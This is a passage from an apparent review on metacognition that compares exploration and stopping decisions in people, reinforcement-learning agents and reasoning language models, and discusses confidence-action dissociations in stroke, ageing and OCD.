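The same study tested a weakness of this method by adding a television to a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. A program predicting which of 50 random channels comes next will be wrong 98% of the time however long it trains, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus. The spam filter that kept requesting labels for coin flips had the same problem. By contrast, the networks in an ensemble would eventually all give each channel a 2% chance, and their disagreement would disappear.

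*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes a maze in which one action filled the agent's view with random pixels. An agent rewarded for prediction errors chose that action endlessly. A version designed to discount unpredictable noise explored this maze as well as it explored one without noise. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the television room as the comparison agent, even after it had found its goal.

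According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward a *fall* in prediction errors. This is much like the judged rate of learning, which leads a student to put down a card when she stops making progress on it.

People are also drawn to noise. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 57 people who moved between 58 images by pressing buttons, looking for a goal worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the images formed a region where most buttons led somewhere at random. Everyone had to find a goal five times, and the layout meant they kept finding the same one.

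Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs searched the random region for as long on later rounds as on earlier ones. An agent seeking information gain would have searched it less over time. These participants had a reason to keep looking, because they knew that better goals existed, but some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring. Poor learning is an unlikely explanation, since 30 of the 57 participants could later redraw the entire path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal. In simulations, agents that seek novelty reproduced the main patterns.

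### Separating the two strategies in people

A person who picks the less familiar slot machine may want information, or may just like gambling. The horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, separates these motives by changing how useful the information is. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes the usual version. Two machines pay out around different averages, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, so the player sees either one payout from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

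When people choose between two slot machines, what they learn from their last choice can't help them, but if they have six choices left, what they learn from the first can improve the other five. Because a fondness for gambling would affect one-choice and six-choice games equally, researchers measure directed exploration by how much more often people pick the machine they have seen only once in six-choice games than in one-choice games. When people have seen two payouts from each machine, researchers measure random exploration by how much more often they pick the machine with the lower average payout in the longer games. People explore more in both ways when the game is longer.

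Zajkowski and colleagues (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain (*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*). This reduced directed exploration but not random exploration, so the two seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

Gershman (2018) distinguished UCB from Thompson sampling by how each responds to uncertainty. In one data set, people played 20 games of ten choices each, and their choices fitted a mixture of the two strategies. (*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) reports 44 participants; other researchers report 45.) Gershman then designed a task in which labels tell players whether a slot machine is "safe", always paying the same amount, or "risky", paying varying amounts. Players learn a safe machine's payout in one try but remain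 uncertain about a risky machine for longer.

If people explore as UCB does, they should lean towards the risky machine when the other is safe. If they use Thompson sampling, they should be less sensitive to differences in value when both machines are risky than when both are safe. In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects in 116 people, who chose the better machine 73% of the time.

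Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated the task with 31 people in a brain scanner and fitted the equation

$$P(\text{option 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

*V* is the difference in estimated value, *RU* is the difference in standard deviation and *TU* is the total uncertainty. The weight on *RU* was 0.175. At that weight, if two machines had the same estimated value but one estimate had a standard deviation 4 points larger, people would choose the less certain machine about 76% of the time. The evidence for random exploration was weaker in this small sample, because the difference between pairs of safe and pairs of risky machines fell just short of significance.

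A preference for risky machines could still reflect a taste for risk, a problem the horizon task handles better. Neither task measures how uncertain the players felt. The uncertainty in the equation is what an ideal learner would have after seeing the same payouts.

### Asking people how sure they are

In the first experiment of *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019), 21 people mostly watched payouts from two machines, estimated each machine's average payout and rated their confidence in the estimate. Their estimates were off by 11 points in the first half of a game and by 8 in the second, while their confidence rose.

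In the second experiment, 30 people made choices on three-quarters of the trials and gave ratings on the rest. Boldt and colleagues counted a choice as exploration if the player picked the machine she had most recently rated lower, which happened on 22% of choices. People explored more when they had little confidence in their estimate for the higher-rated machine. Confidence in the lower-rated machine did not reliably predict exploration by itself.

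Boldt and colleagues describe this as an uncertainty bonus, but UCB predicts different behaviour. In the restaurant example, raising the standard deviation for the noodle bar from 2 to 10 makes a UCB diner return there, because it increases the noodle bar's bonus. Under Thompson sampling, the same change makes her slightly more likely to try the Georgian restaurant. The players' behaviour is therefore closer to Thompson sampling, although under that rule uncertainty about the inferior option also affects the choice.

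The apparent exploration might instead reflect outdated ratings, because players rated the machines on only a quarter of trials. A player who was unsure which machine was better might have changed her mind since the last rating and chosen the machine she now preferred.

People may also change how they respond to uncertainty. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people seek uncertain options when exploring but avoid them when overall uncertainty is high. An uncertainty bonus with a fixed positive weight cannot produce this avoidance, because it always makes uncertain options more attractive.

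### Whose uncertainty is it?

The standard deviation in the UCB bonus measures the diner's uncertainty about a restaurant's average score, not how much the kitchen's meals vary from night to night. A regular at the Georgian restaurant would therefore have a smaller bonus for eating there. Even if its scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, after 100 visits she would know the average to within about 2 points.

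In Boldt and colleagues' second experiment, players were less confident about machines with more variable payouts, and their confidence did not reliably rise as a game went on. Their ratings therefore reflected how variable the payouts were as well as how much they knew about the machines.

Exploration is arguably metacognitive because the diner gives up five expected points to improve her own estimate. She does this by acting in the world, but so does a student who turns over a flashcard. On this view, exploration regulates cognition whenever the agent chooses an action for its effect on her knowledge.

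However, the UCB rule only compares 62 with 65. A bonus of 10 points, once added to the estimate, affects the choice in the same way as better food. An agent can even explore without any measure of uncertainty. The animal in the opt-out simulation kept only a running value for each option. If all its values started at 100, it would try one option, get less than expected, move to the next and eventually sample them all.

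The horizon task helps distinguish exploring to learn from overoptimism, because an agent that explores to learn should stop when it can no longer use what it learns. An overoptimistic animal would try new options just as readily on its last choice, and so would a UCB program with a fixed *c*. People explore less when they have one choice left, which suggests that they value the information separately from the payout. Human exploration is therefore a better candidate for cognitive regulation than UCB, the algorithm that researchers use to describe it.

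People may not be able to report this distinction. In *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* (Solopchuk and Dayan, 2025), 250 people played a horizon task and rated their confidence that a choice would bring more immediate reward, or more reward in total. After exploring, they should have been more confident about total reward than about immediate reward. They did explore more in longer games, but the expected difference in confidence did not appear. If people regulate their learning here, they may do so procedurally, without thinking about what they know.

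### Do language models explore too little?

Many language models keep choosing options that have already brought rewards, at least without special training, according to earlier work cited in *When Greedy Wins* (2025). Part of the problem is that they do not infer the need to explore from a broad objective. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models lost fewer points on slot-machine problems when the prompt explicitly told them to explore than when it gave them only such an objective.

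Reasoning before each choice also helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave Gershman's 20-game task to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. With reasoning turned on, the models showed about as much directed and random exploration as people. They did less well in a second task, with four machines whose average payouts drifted over 300 choices. The 31 human participants lost the fewest points, and the models' directed exploration was less effective. In this task, a machine that was poor 50 choices ago may now be the best, so players have to recognise when an old estimate is no longer reliable. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

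One advantage language models have over the simple algorithms is that they can use the meanings of words. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found them useful for suggesting which options to try when there were very many options with informative descriptions. For example, a diner choosing among 5,000 restaurants cannot visit them all, so she has to start with those whose descriptions sound promising.

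The same knowledge can mislead. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows that option labels bias how models explore. Models also explored substantially more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive, even though payouts of −60 and −40 pose the same problem as payouts of 40 and 60. Austin and colleagues suggest that models expect rewards on the scale common in their training data. A model that expects positive scores would treat −40 as a bad result and try another option, just as the overoptimistic animal did. In that case, it would explore because rewards fell short of its expectations, and it would not need to monitor its uncertainty.

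In *When Greedy Wins*, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised models' scores on bandit problems, and the skills from reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds of problem. But higher scores need not come from more exploration, and the study found that a bias towards exploitation emerged during training.

Training an agent only to complete tasks may not teach it to use a chance to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared agents trained only to complete tasks with agents also trained to explore. Some tests began with a separate exploration stage, which helped the task-only agents little and sometimes made their results worse. The agents trained to explore benefited from this stage, and they also did better than the task-only agents when they had to start the task immediately.

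These experiments change prompts, labels, rewards and training. To find out whether uncertainty drives a model's exploration, researchers could use steering to change the model's confidence in one option's value without changing its estimate of that value. They could also tell the model whether it has one choice left or six. A model that explores to learn should respond to the steering only when it has six choices left.

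### Five questions about exploration

| Question | UCB or Thompson sampling | Agent with a novelty bonus | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it monitor? | The uncertainty of each value estimate | How new or unpredictable its observations are | Past rewards, and possibly uncertainty; labels and the sign of rewards also affect it |
| What does it regulate? | Which option it tries, and so which estimate improves | Which situations it seeks out and learns from | Which option it tries or where it looks |
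| Does changing the signal change the outcome? | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Not directly tested in these experiments |
| Where is the rule? | In code | The bonus is in code, and the resulting behaviour is in trained weights | In trained weights and the prompt |
| Do the results feed back into monitoring? | Yes, after every reward | Yes, but noise can keep the bonus high indefinitely | They can, because each reward enters the text it reads before the next choice |

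## Adjusting how long to compute

Someone working on a hard problem can give the answer she has or spend more time looking for a better one. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also have to stop at some point.

### When people stop thinking

People are usually less confident in answers that took them longer. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman (2026) argues that this counts against discrepancy reduction, which assumes that people work on a problem until they reach a fixed level of confidence. If they did, they would be equally confident in quick and slow answers.

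In 2014, Ackerman proposed the diminishing criterion model, in which the confidence a person requires falls as time passes. If *c*(*t*) is her confidence after *t* seconds, *c*₀ the level she requires at first, *k* the rate at which it falls and *T* the longest she will spend, she stops when

$$c(t) \geq c_0 - kt \quad \text{or} \quad t \geq T$$

Suppose she starts by requiring 90%, lowers this by half a point per second and allows herself 80 seconds.

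| Problem | Confidence at the start | Rise per second | Time spent | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 1.5 points | 10 seconds | 85% |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 points | 60 seconds | 60% |
| Hard | 20% | 0.1 points | 80 seconds | 28% |

Ackerman asked people to look for a word that forms a phrase with each of three others, and to rate their confidence every 15 seconds as they worked. Their confidence rose during each problem, but they ended up less confident in the answers that took longer.

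Participants who could respond "I don't know" still submitted slow answers in which they had little confidence. Someone who required a fixed level of confidence would have withheld those answers. This is evidence against the simpler explanation suggested by the memorizing-effort heuristic, that people take slowness as a sign of error. Perhaps participants disliked admitting ignorance, but in a later experiment with word analogies, people opted out no more often when the button offered to skip the question instead of saying "I don't know".

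Ackerman's 2026 study adds a third rule, under which people give up once their confidence falls below an opt-out criterion. Across three experiments with 596 people, this criterion did not change with time. In one of them, 42 undergraduates averaged 30% confidence in the answers they withheld, whether they had worked briefly or at length. With a stable criterion, people can abandon hopeless problems early, but these students spent about as long on the analogies they gave up on (32 seconds) as on those they answered (30 seconds), perhaps because they had to choose an answer before they could opt out.

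### A network that learns when to halt

Many neural networks do the same amount of computation for every input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network repeat its processing step and learn how many times to do so. At each step, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1. It stops when the sum of these values reaches a threshold just below 1, such as 0.99.

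Suppose the halting values on one input are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Step | Halting value | Sum so far | Weight of this step in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The network stops after step 4. Its output is a weighted average of the four steps' results, and the last step gets whatever weight remains, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Graves calls this the remainder, *R*, and adds it to the number of steps, *N*, to get the "ponder cost". Training minimises

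$$\text{error} + \tau\,(N + R)$$

where τ is the price of computation. The ponder cost here is 4.4. If the first halting value had been 0.5, the sum would have reached 1.0 at step 3 and the cost would have been 3.3. Training therefore raises the early values wherever the later steps do too little to reduce the error. Without the penalty, Graves warns, a network would tend to ponder every input for as long as it could. Designers can also impose a hard limit on the number of steps, much like the time limit in Ackerman's model.

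Training does not require the halting value to estimate whether the answer is correct, even though the value looks like growing confidence. A network could learn to take four steps on long inputs and two on short ones, in which case it would be responding to the input instead of monitoring its own progress.

Early exit uses an explicit measure of confidence. The designer adds an output to each of several layers of a network, and processing ends at the first output whose top answer has a probability above a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, an image whose top answer has a probability of 60% at the first output, 75% at the second and 93% at the third exits at the third. An image that never gets past 80% goes through every layer. This is discrepancy reduction, except that processing also stops at the last layer if the cut-off hasn't been reached. The designer chooses the cut-off, whereas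 a network with adaptive computation time learns when to halt and the designer sets only the penalty for each step.

### Longer reasoning on harder problems

A reasoning model can vary its computation by writing more or fewer tokens before it answers. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues compared the number of these tokens with the time people took on the same problems. The published 2025 version covered seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

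*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 among individual problems of the same kind and reached 0.97 among the averages for different kinds. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven data points.

Most later studies found the same relationship. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found it in content moderation decisions, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it in choices between explanations, after controlling for question length. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when the task involved invented words.

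Models and people differ, however, in how long they persist with attempts that fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data on the grid puzzles. When people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, partly because some people gave up after a few moves. Among the models, failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. On a third task, involving relations between items, the result for models depended on how Wang fitted the data.

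Roughly the same problems are therefore hard for models and people, but the two seem to differ in when they give up. These models may have no equivalent of Ackerman's opt-out criterion.

### Too much thought on easy problems

Models often keep reasoning after they have finished the useful work. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that on simple puzzles, reasoning models often reached the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) concludes that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough for routine maths problems, though models may write thousands.

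Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cut reasoning off at successive points and found that accuracy after full reasoning was 9 percentage points below its peak. This gap overstates what a model could gain in practice by stopping earlier, because the researchers located the peak after seeing the results.

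In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often three open-weight models arrived at an answer before stopping. In about 87% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed it five to nine times. One check is sensible and a second may be too, but each check that agrees with the last should leave less reason for another.

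### The dispute over the hardest puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose size they could adjust, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles grew, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 at first wrote more reasoning. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

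*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767, but the same simple procedure determines each move. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. When given only solvable versions, Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs.

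The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Gemini still failed from about eight disks even when it had to supply only a few moves at a time, so output length does not fully explain the failures. It also wrote less per request on the towers it could not solve, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret as implicit recognition that the task was infeasible. If so, this would be a form of opting out. But when two copies of the model worked together, they kept writing at length and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

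Newer results do not show a general fall in effort. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose steadily with difficulty for essentially every model. *TopoBench* (2026) recorded 464 attempts in which DeepSeek V3.2 explicitly gave up on a puzzle. These attempts averaged 42,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for correct solutions, and none used fewer than 22,000. The model seems to have given up when it neared its limit, whereas people also gave up on some of the grid puzzles after only a few moves.

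Models might be able to stop early when an attempt is not going to reach an answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* found that on hard competition problems, some attempts never settle on an answer however many tokens they get. A simple classifier could identify these attempts from the model's internal activity after only 150 tokens, but the model kept generating.

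### Three reasons to write more

A model might write more on a hard problem for any of three reasons.

1. The problem takes more steps, as long multiplication takes more writing than addition.
2. Training rewarded longer output, or taught the model to write at length on certain kinds of problem.
3. The model continues because its confidence is low.

Only the last of these explanations involves monitoring that affects control, and a correlation between length and difficulty fits all three. Hu and Wang found that models wrote more on the harder version of an arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, for example when it had three numbers instead of two. They take this as evidence against mere wordiness. The result fits the first explanation well, that harder problems need more steps, since a third number requires another addition. But a need for more steps cannot easily explain why a model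 proposes the same answer eight times.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupted models during reasoning and asked for a trial answer. When a model gave its trial answer a low probability, further reasoning often corrected it. When the probability was high, further reasoning added little on average, but models often continued. Confidence was therefore a good indicator of whether more reasoning would help, but the models did not use it fully. Training them to predict this confidence made their reasoning more efficient, even though it did not directly teach them when to stop.

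Developers can also have outside code end the reasoning when confidence in a trial answer passes a cut-off, which is early exit applied to text. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* estimated the best results that different stopping methods could achieve. Ending each attempt according to its progress had at least as much potential as fixing a token budget in advance, and choosing a thinking mode for each problem had the least. Existing methods fell short of these estimates.

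### Steering confidence during reasoning

To separate the third explanation from the others, researchers have to change a model's confidence without changing the problem. In March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established whether activation steering could do this when uncertainty is spread over a long stretch of reasoning.

By November, Cheng and colleagues had tried it. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer. They then built a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings and used it to steer the models from the middle of their reasoning onwards.

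| Steering | Change in remaining length | Change in number of further proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | 1,323 tokens shorter | 4.2 fewer |
| Towards low confidence | 2,511 tokens longer | 4.8 more |

Accuracy hardly changed. But when the researchers steered towards high confidence from the first token, one model's score on competition maths fell from 81% to 76%, so some of the low confidence that keeps a model working is evidently useful.

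The vector might have made models stop directly, without acting through their confidence. A similar doubt applied to Gemma's abstention. To check, Cheng and colleagues built a second vector, for stopping, from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. This stopping vector changed whether models went back over their work but had little effect on their stated confidence, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the first vector. Confidence and stopping therefore seem to be separate inside these models, with confidence influencing stopping.

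Steering shows that confidence can influence when a model stops, but a model may normally stop on some other basis. Without any intervention, activity along the confidence direction predicted stopping in two of the three models, but not in the third, which had learned to reason by imitating another model's output.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It found a direction in a smaller imitation-trained model that controlled how long the model reasoned about maths. This direction was almost unrelated to another one linked to confidence, and steering the confidence-linked direction did not control when the model stopped. However, the researchers had derived the confidence-linked direction from a guessing game, so it may not represent confidence in a maths answer. Imitation may also teach a model how long reasoning usually is without teaching it to respond to its own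 doubt. Hu and Wang cite a finding consistent with this possibility, that imitation-trained models matched human response times much less closely (a correlation of 0.34) than the models they had learned from (0.64).

The third explanation is therefore at least partly right for some models. The repeated proposals and the needless work on easy problems suggest that habits from training also matter.

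### Who turns the dial

Users can now choose how much a model thinks. OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini has a similar control. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1-Flash. Raising its effort from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. However, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher settings often bring only small improvements.

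A person who turns up the setting for how long a model computes is regulating the model from outside, as a teacher does by giving students more time for an exam. The students still decide how to divide that time among the questions. To study how a model regulates itself, researchers therefore need to hold the setting fixed and compare how long the model computes on different problems.

Hu and Wang did this at three settings of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. The setting barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic, and the correlation with human times across kinds of problem was about 0.89 at all three settings. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how a model divides its effort. DeepSeek's figures show that a setting can have a much larger effect in other models. A rule learned in training might still be "continue while unsure", so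 we can't tell from Hu and Wang's result whether confidence is involved.

Current models divide their effort unevenly. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. Stronger models spent a larger share of their thinking on the hard tasks than weaker ones did, although they did not think more overall. Good regulation would produce this pattern, but stronger models may just know more quick methods for the easy tasks.

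### Does length affect confidence?

Koriat's students were less confident in slow answers even when speed was unrelated to accuracy. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* likewise discusses the possibility that people use how long a decision took as a cue to whether it was right.

In models, as in Ackerman's participants, confidence can rise during a problem and still be lower on the problems that take longest. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models' wording usually becomes more confident as they approach a final answer. Yet Wang found that failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more expressions of doubt than successful ones of the same length. This difference must come from something other than length, such as a lack of progress.

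As its reasoning gets longer, a model may also require less confidence before it answers. Cheng and colleagues saw some attempts end with a resigned phrase, such as "Given how much time I have spent", followed by an answer in which the model expressed little confidence. The diminishing criterion model predicts this pattern in people. However, such endings were only occasional, and a model might have picked up the phrase from human writing.

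Researchers could test both effects by inserting neutral filler into a model's reasoning. If length itself is a cue, the filler should lower the model's confidence in its answer. If length lowers the criterion, the model should accept an answer it would otherwise have rechecked.

### Five questions about stopping

| Question | Adaptive computation time | Early exit | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
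| What does it monitor? | A learned halting value, which need not reflect confidence | The probability of the current answer | Confidence in part, along with the kind of problem and possibly the time spent |
| What does it regulate? | How many steps it spends on an input | How many layers, or how much reasoning, it uses | How long it reasons and how often it rechecks an answer |
| Does changing the signal change the outcome? | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes in three models of one size; a different confidence-linked signal had no such effect in a smaller one |
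| Where is the rule? | In trained weights, with the price of each step set by the designer | In code | In trained weights, within an effort setting that the user or developer chooses |
| Do the results feed back into monitoring? | Yes, after every step | Yes, until it exits | Yes, because the model reads what it has written before it decides whether to continue |

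## Accurate confidence that is not acted on

A reasoning model makes poor use of accurate confidence if it keeps rechecking an answer in which it already has high confidence. Similarly, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may know that the front door is locked and still go back to check it.

Suppose two students, Aino and Pekka, each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and both may leave questions blank. Aino can tell exactly which of her answers are wrong but submits all 100. Pekka leaves 40 questions blank because he feels unsure about them, but his doubts are unrelated to whether he is right. Both get about 60% of their submitted answers right. Aino could raise that percentage by acting on her doubts, but Pekka would first have to get better at telling which of his answers are wrong.

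Their scores cannot show this, and neither can a measurement of confidence alone. Researchers need to know both how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely decisions follow confidence. When one of these links works and the other fails, psychologists call it a dissociation. If every known case were like Aino's, control might simply be more fragile than monitoring. Researchers need cases like Pekka's to show that either can fail while the other still works.

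### Stroke and ageing

*Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* describes four people who come close to this pattern. Patients R4 and R5 based their restudy time on their judgments of learning, as healthy people did, but those judgments predicted recall very poorly. Patients L3 and L5 made fairly accurate judgments but did not use them to decide how long to restudy.

L3 and L5 did, however, spend longer on pairs that they judged easier or had already recalled. Their judgments may therefore have influenced their study, but through a bad rule. Favouring easy pairs can be sensible when time is short, as Metcalfe and Kornell argue, but restudying known pairs is not.

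A milder problem of this kind may contribute to memory decline in old age. In *Age differences in the allocation of study time account for age differences*, Dunlosky and Connor (1997) had younger and older adults learn word pairs over several rounds. In each round, participants studied at their own pace, judged how likely they were to recall each pair, and took a test. Both groups' judgments were highly accurate. Correlations suggested that both groups used their monitoring to divide up their study time, but these correlations were weaker for the older adults, and a second study ruled out faster forgetting as the reason. Dunlosky and Connor conclude that older adults use their monitoring less and that this lowers their recall.

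Other work suggests that the weakness lies in control. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* cites many studies in which older people monitored their memory about as well as younger people. In *An Individual Differences Approach to Study Time Allocation across the Adult Lifespan*, Krueger tested adults aged 20 to 86 and found that older people made poorer use of their earlier results when allocating study time. In one of the paper's two studies, Krueger could rule out the possibility that older people were less aware of those results.

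Still, older learners may be acting on what they know even when the correlation is small. *Exploring Age-Related Metamemory Differences using Modified Brier Scores and Hierarchical Clustering* describes evidence that younger adults prioritize valuable items whether easy or hard, while older adults prioritize them only if they are also easy. An older learner might decide that the hardest pairs are beyond her and divide her time evenly among the rest. Her study time would then correlate only weakly with her judgments, even though she had used those judgments to decide which pairs to skip.

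### Catching particles with a bucket

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx et al., 2017) compared 24 people with OCD and 25 without it. On each trial, participants placed a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch a particle that would fly out from the centre, then rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of catching it. The particles landed around the same spot, with a standard deviation of 12 degrees, until the spot jumped, which happened once every eight trials on average.

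If *b* is the position of the bucket and *X* is where the particle lands, the learning rate on trial *t* is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{b_{t+1} - b_t}{X_t - b_t}$$

If the bucket is at 100 degrees and the particle lands at 120, someone who moves the bucket to 110 has a learning rate of 0.5. The rate should be close to 1 after a jump, because old particles are no longer informative. It should fall as particles accumulate around the new spot, because each one then adds little information. A person should therefore move the bucket less as she becomes more confident.

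The participants with OCD moved the bucket too much, with an average learning rate of 0.52 compared with 0.31 in the control group. Yet their confidence fell after jumps and recovered over the next few trials much as it did in the control group. Changes in confidence were less closely related to changes in the bucket's position in the OCD group (regression coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.12 in the control group), and the link was weakest in people with the most severe symptoms. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that people with OCD form an accurate picture of their surroundings but fail to use it.

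Vaghi and colleagues found that confidence rose and fell normally, but their comparison of the groups could not show whether its overall level was normal, because they standardised each person's ratings around her own average. Someone whose ratings ranged from 20 to 50 could therefore look identical to someone whose ratings ranged from 60 to 90. Using unstandardised ratings in a different task, Hoven, Rouault and colleagues (2023) found that 40 people with OCD were less confident than 40 healthy people (*Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*).

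The ratings also concerned the participant's own bucket, which was 36 degrees wide. Leaving jumps aside, someone who always moves the bucket to where the last particle landed has a 71% chance of catching the next one, however long the spot stays put. Someone who averages the particles also has a 71% chance after one particle, but an 82% chance after four. A few people in the OCD group followed the last particle. If their confidence kept rising as the averagers' did, it accurately reflected the surroundings but not their own chances, which stayed the same.

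### Does the finding hold up?

Three later studies used versions of the same task. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* (Seow and Gillan, 2020) and *Consistency within change* (Loosen, Seow and Hauser, 2024) tested members of the public online. *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues, 2022) tested young people aged 12 to 19.

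| Study | Participants | Weaker link between confidence and action? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghi and colleagues | 24 adults with OCD, 25 without | Yes | Larger bucket moves; similar rise and fall of confidence |
| Seow and Gillan | 437 adults with varying symptoms | Yes | Inflated confidence that responded less to evidence; normal bucket moves |
| Marzuki and colleagues | 27 adolescents with OCD, 46 without | No (0.044 and 0.053) | Larger bucket moves, especially after small errors |
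| Loosen and colleagues | 219 adults with varying symptoms | No | No link between symptoms and either confidence or bucket moves |

Seow and Gillan reproduced the weak link between confidence and action, and found that it was most closely associated with a general tendency towards compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts. But people high in that tendency had faulty confidence and ordinary actions, the reverse of the earlier finding. Either fault can lower the correlation between confidence and action, so a measure of coupling cannot identify the fault by itself.

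The healthy adolescents had about as weak a link between confidence and action as the adults with OCD in the 2017 study, so a weak link is not specific to the disorder. The strength of the link is also not a very stable trait. When Loosen and colleagues tested people twice, almost three months apart, the agreement between the two measurements was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect.

The link between confidence and behavior may also depend on the task. In *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025), 600 people chose between relying on memory, for 10 points per correct response, and using reminders, for between 2 and 9. Someone who remembers 60% of items unaided and all of them with reminders should use reminders whenever a correct response with them earns more than 6 points. On average, participants used reminders somewhat more than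 was optimal for them. More compulsive people had higher confidence relative to their actual memory and a weaker preference for reminders, but they relied on their confidence as much as others did. Their higher confidence explained only part of the weaker preference.

The separation between confidence and action that Vaghi and colleagues found is therefore plausible but not an established feature of OCD. The evidence is stronger for the large behavioural difference between their groups than for the claim that the OCD group's confidence was accurate.

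In schizophrenia, it can be equally hard to tell whether monitoring or control is impaired. Loosen and colleagues cite a study with a similar task in which people with schizophrenia tended towards extremes, either hardly responding to new evidence or adjusting to it completely. They might have been ignoring their confidence, or faithfully acting on confidence that was stuck too high or too low. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need confidence ratings on each trial as well as the movements, and a check on whether the ratings fit the evidence.

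### The MIRROR benchmark

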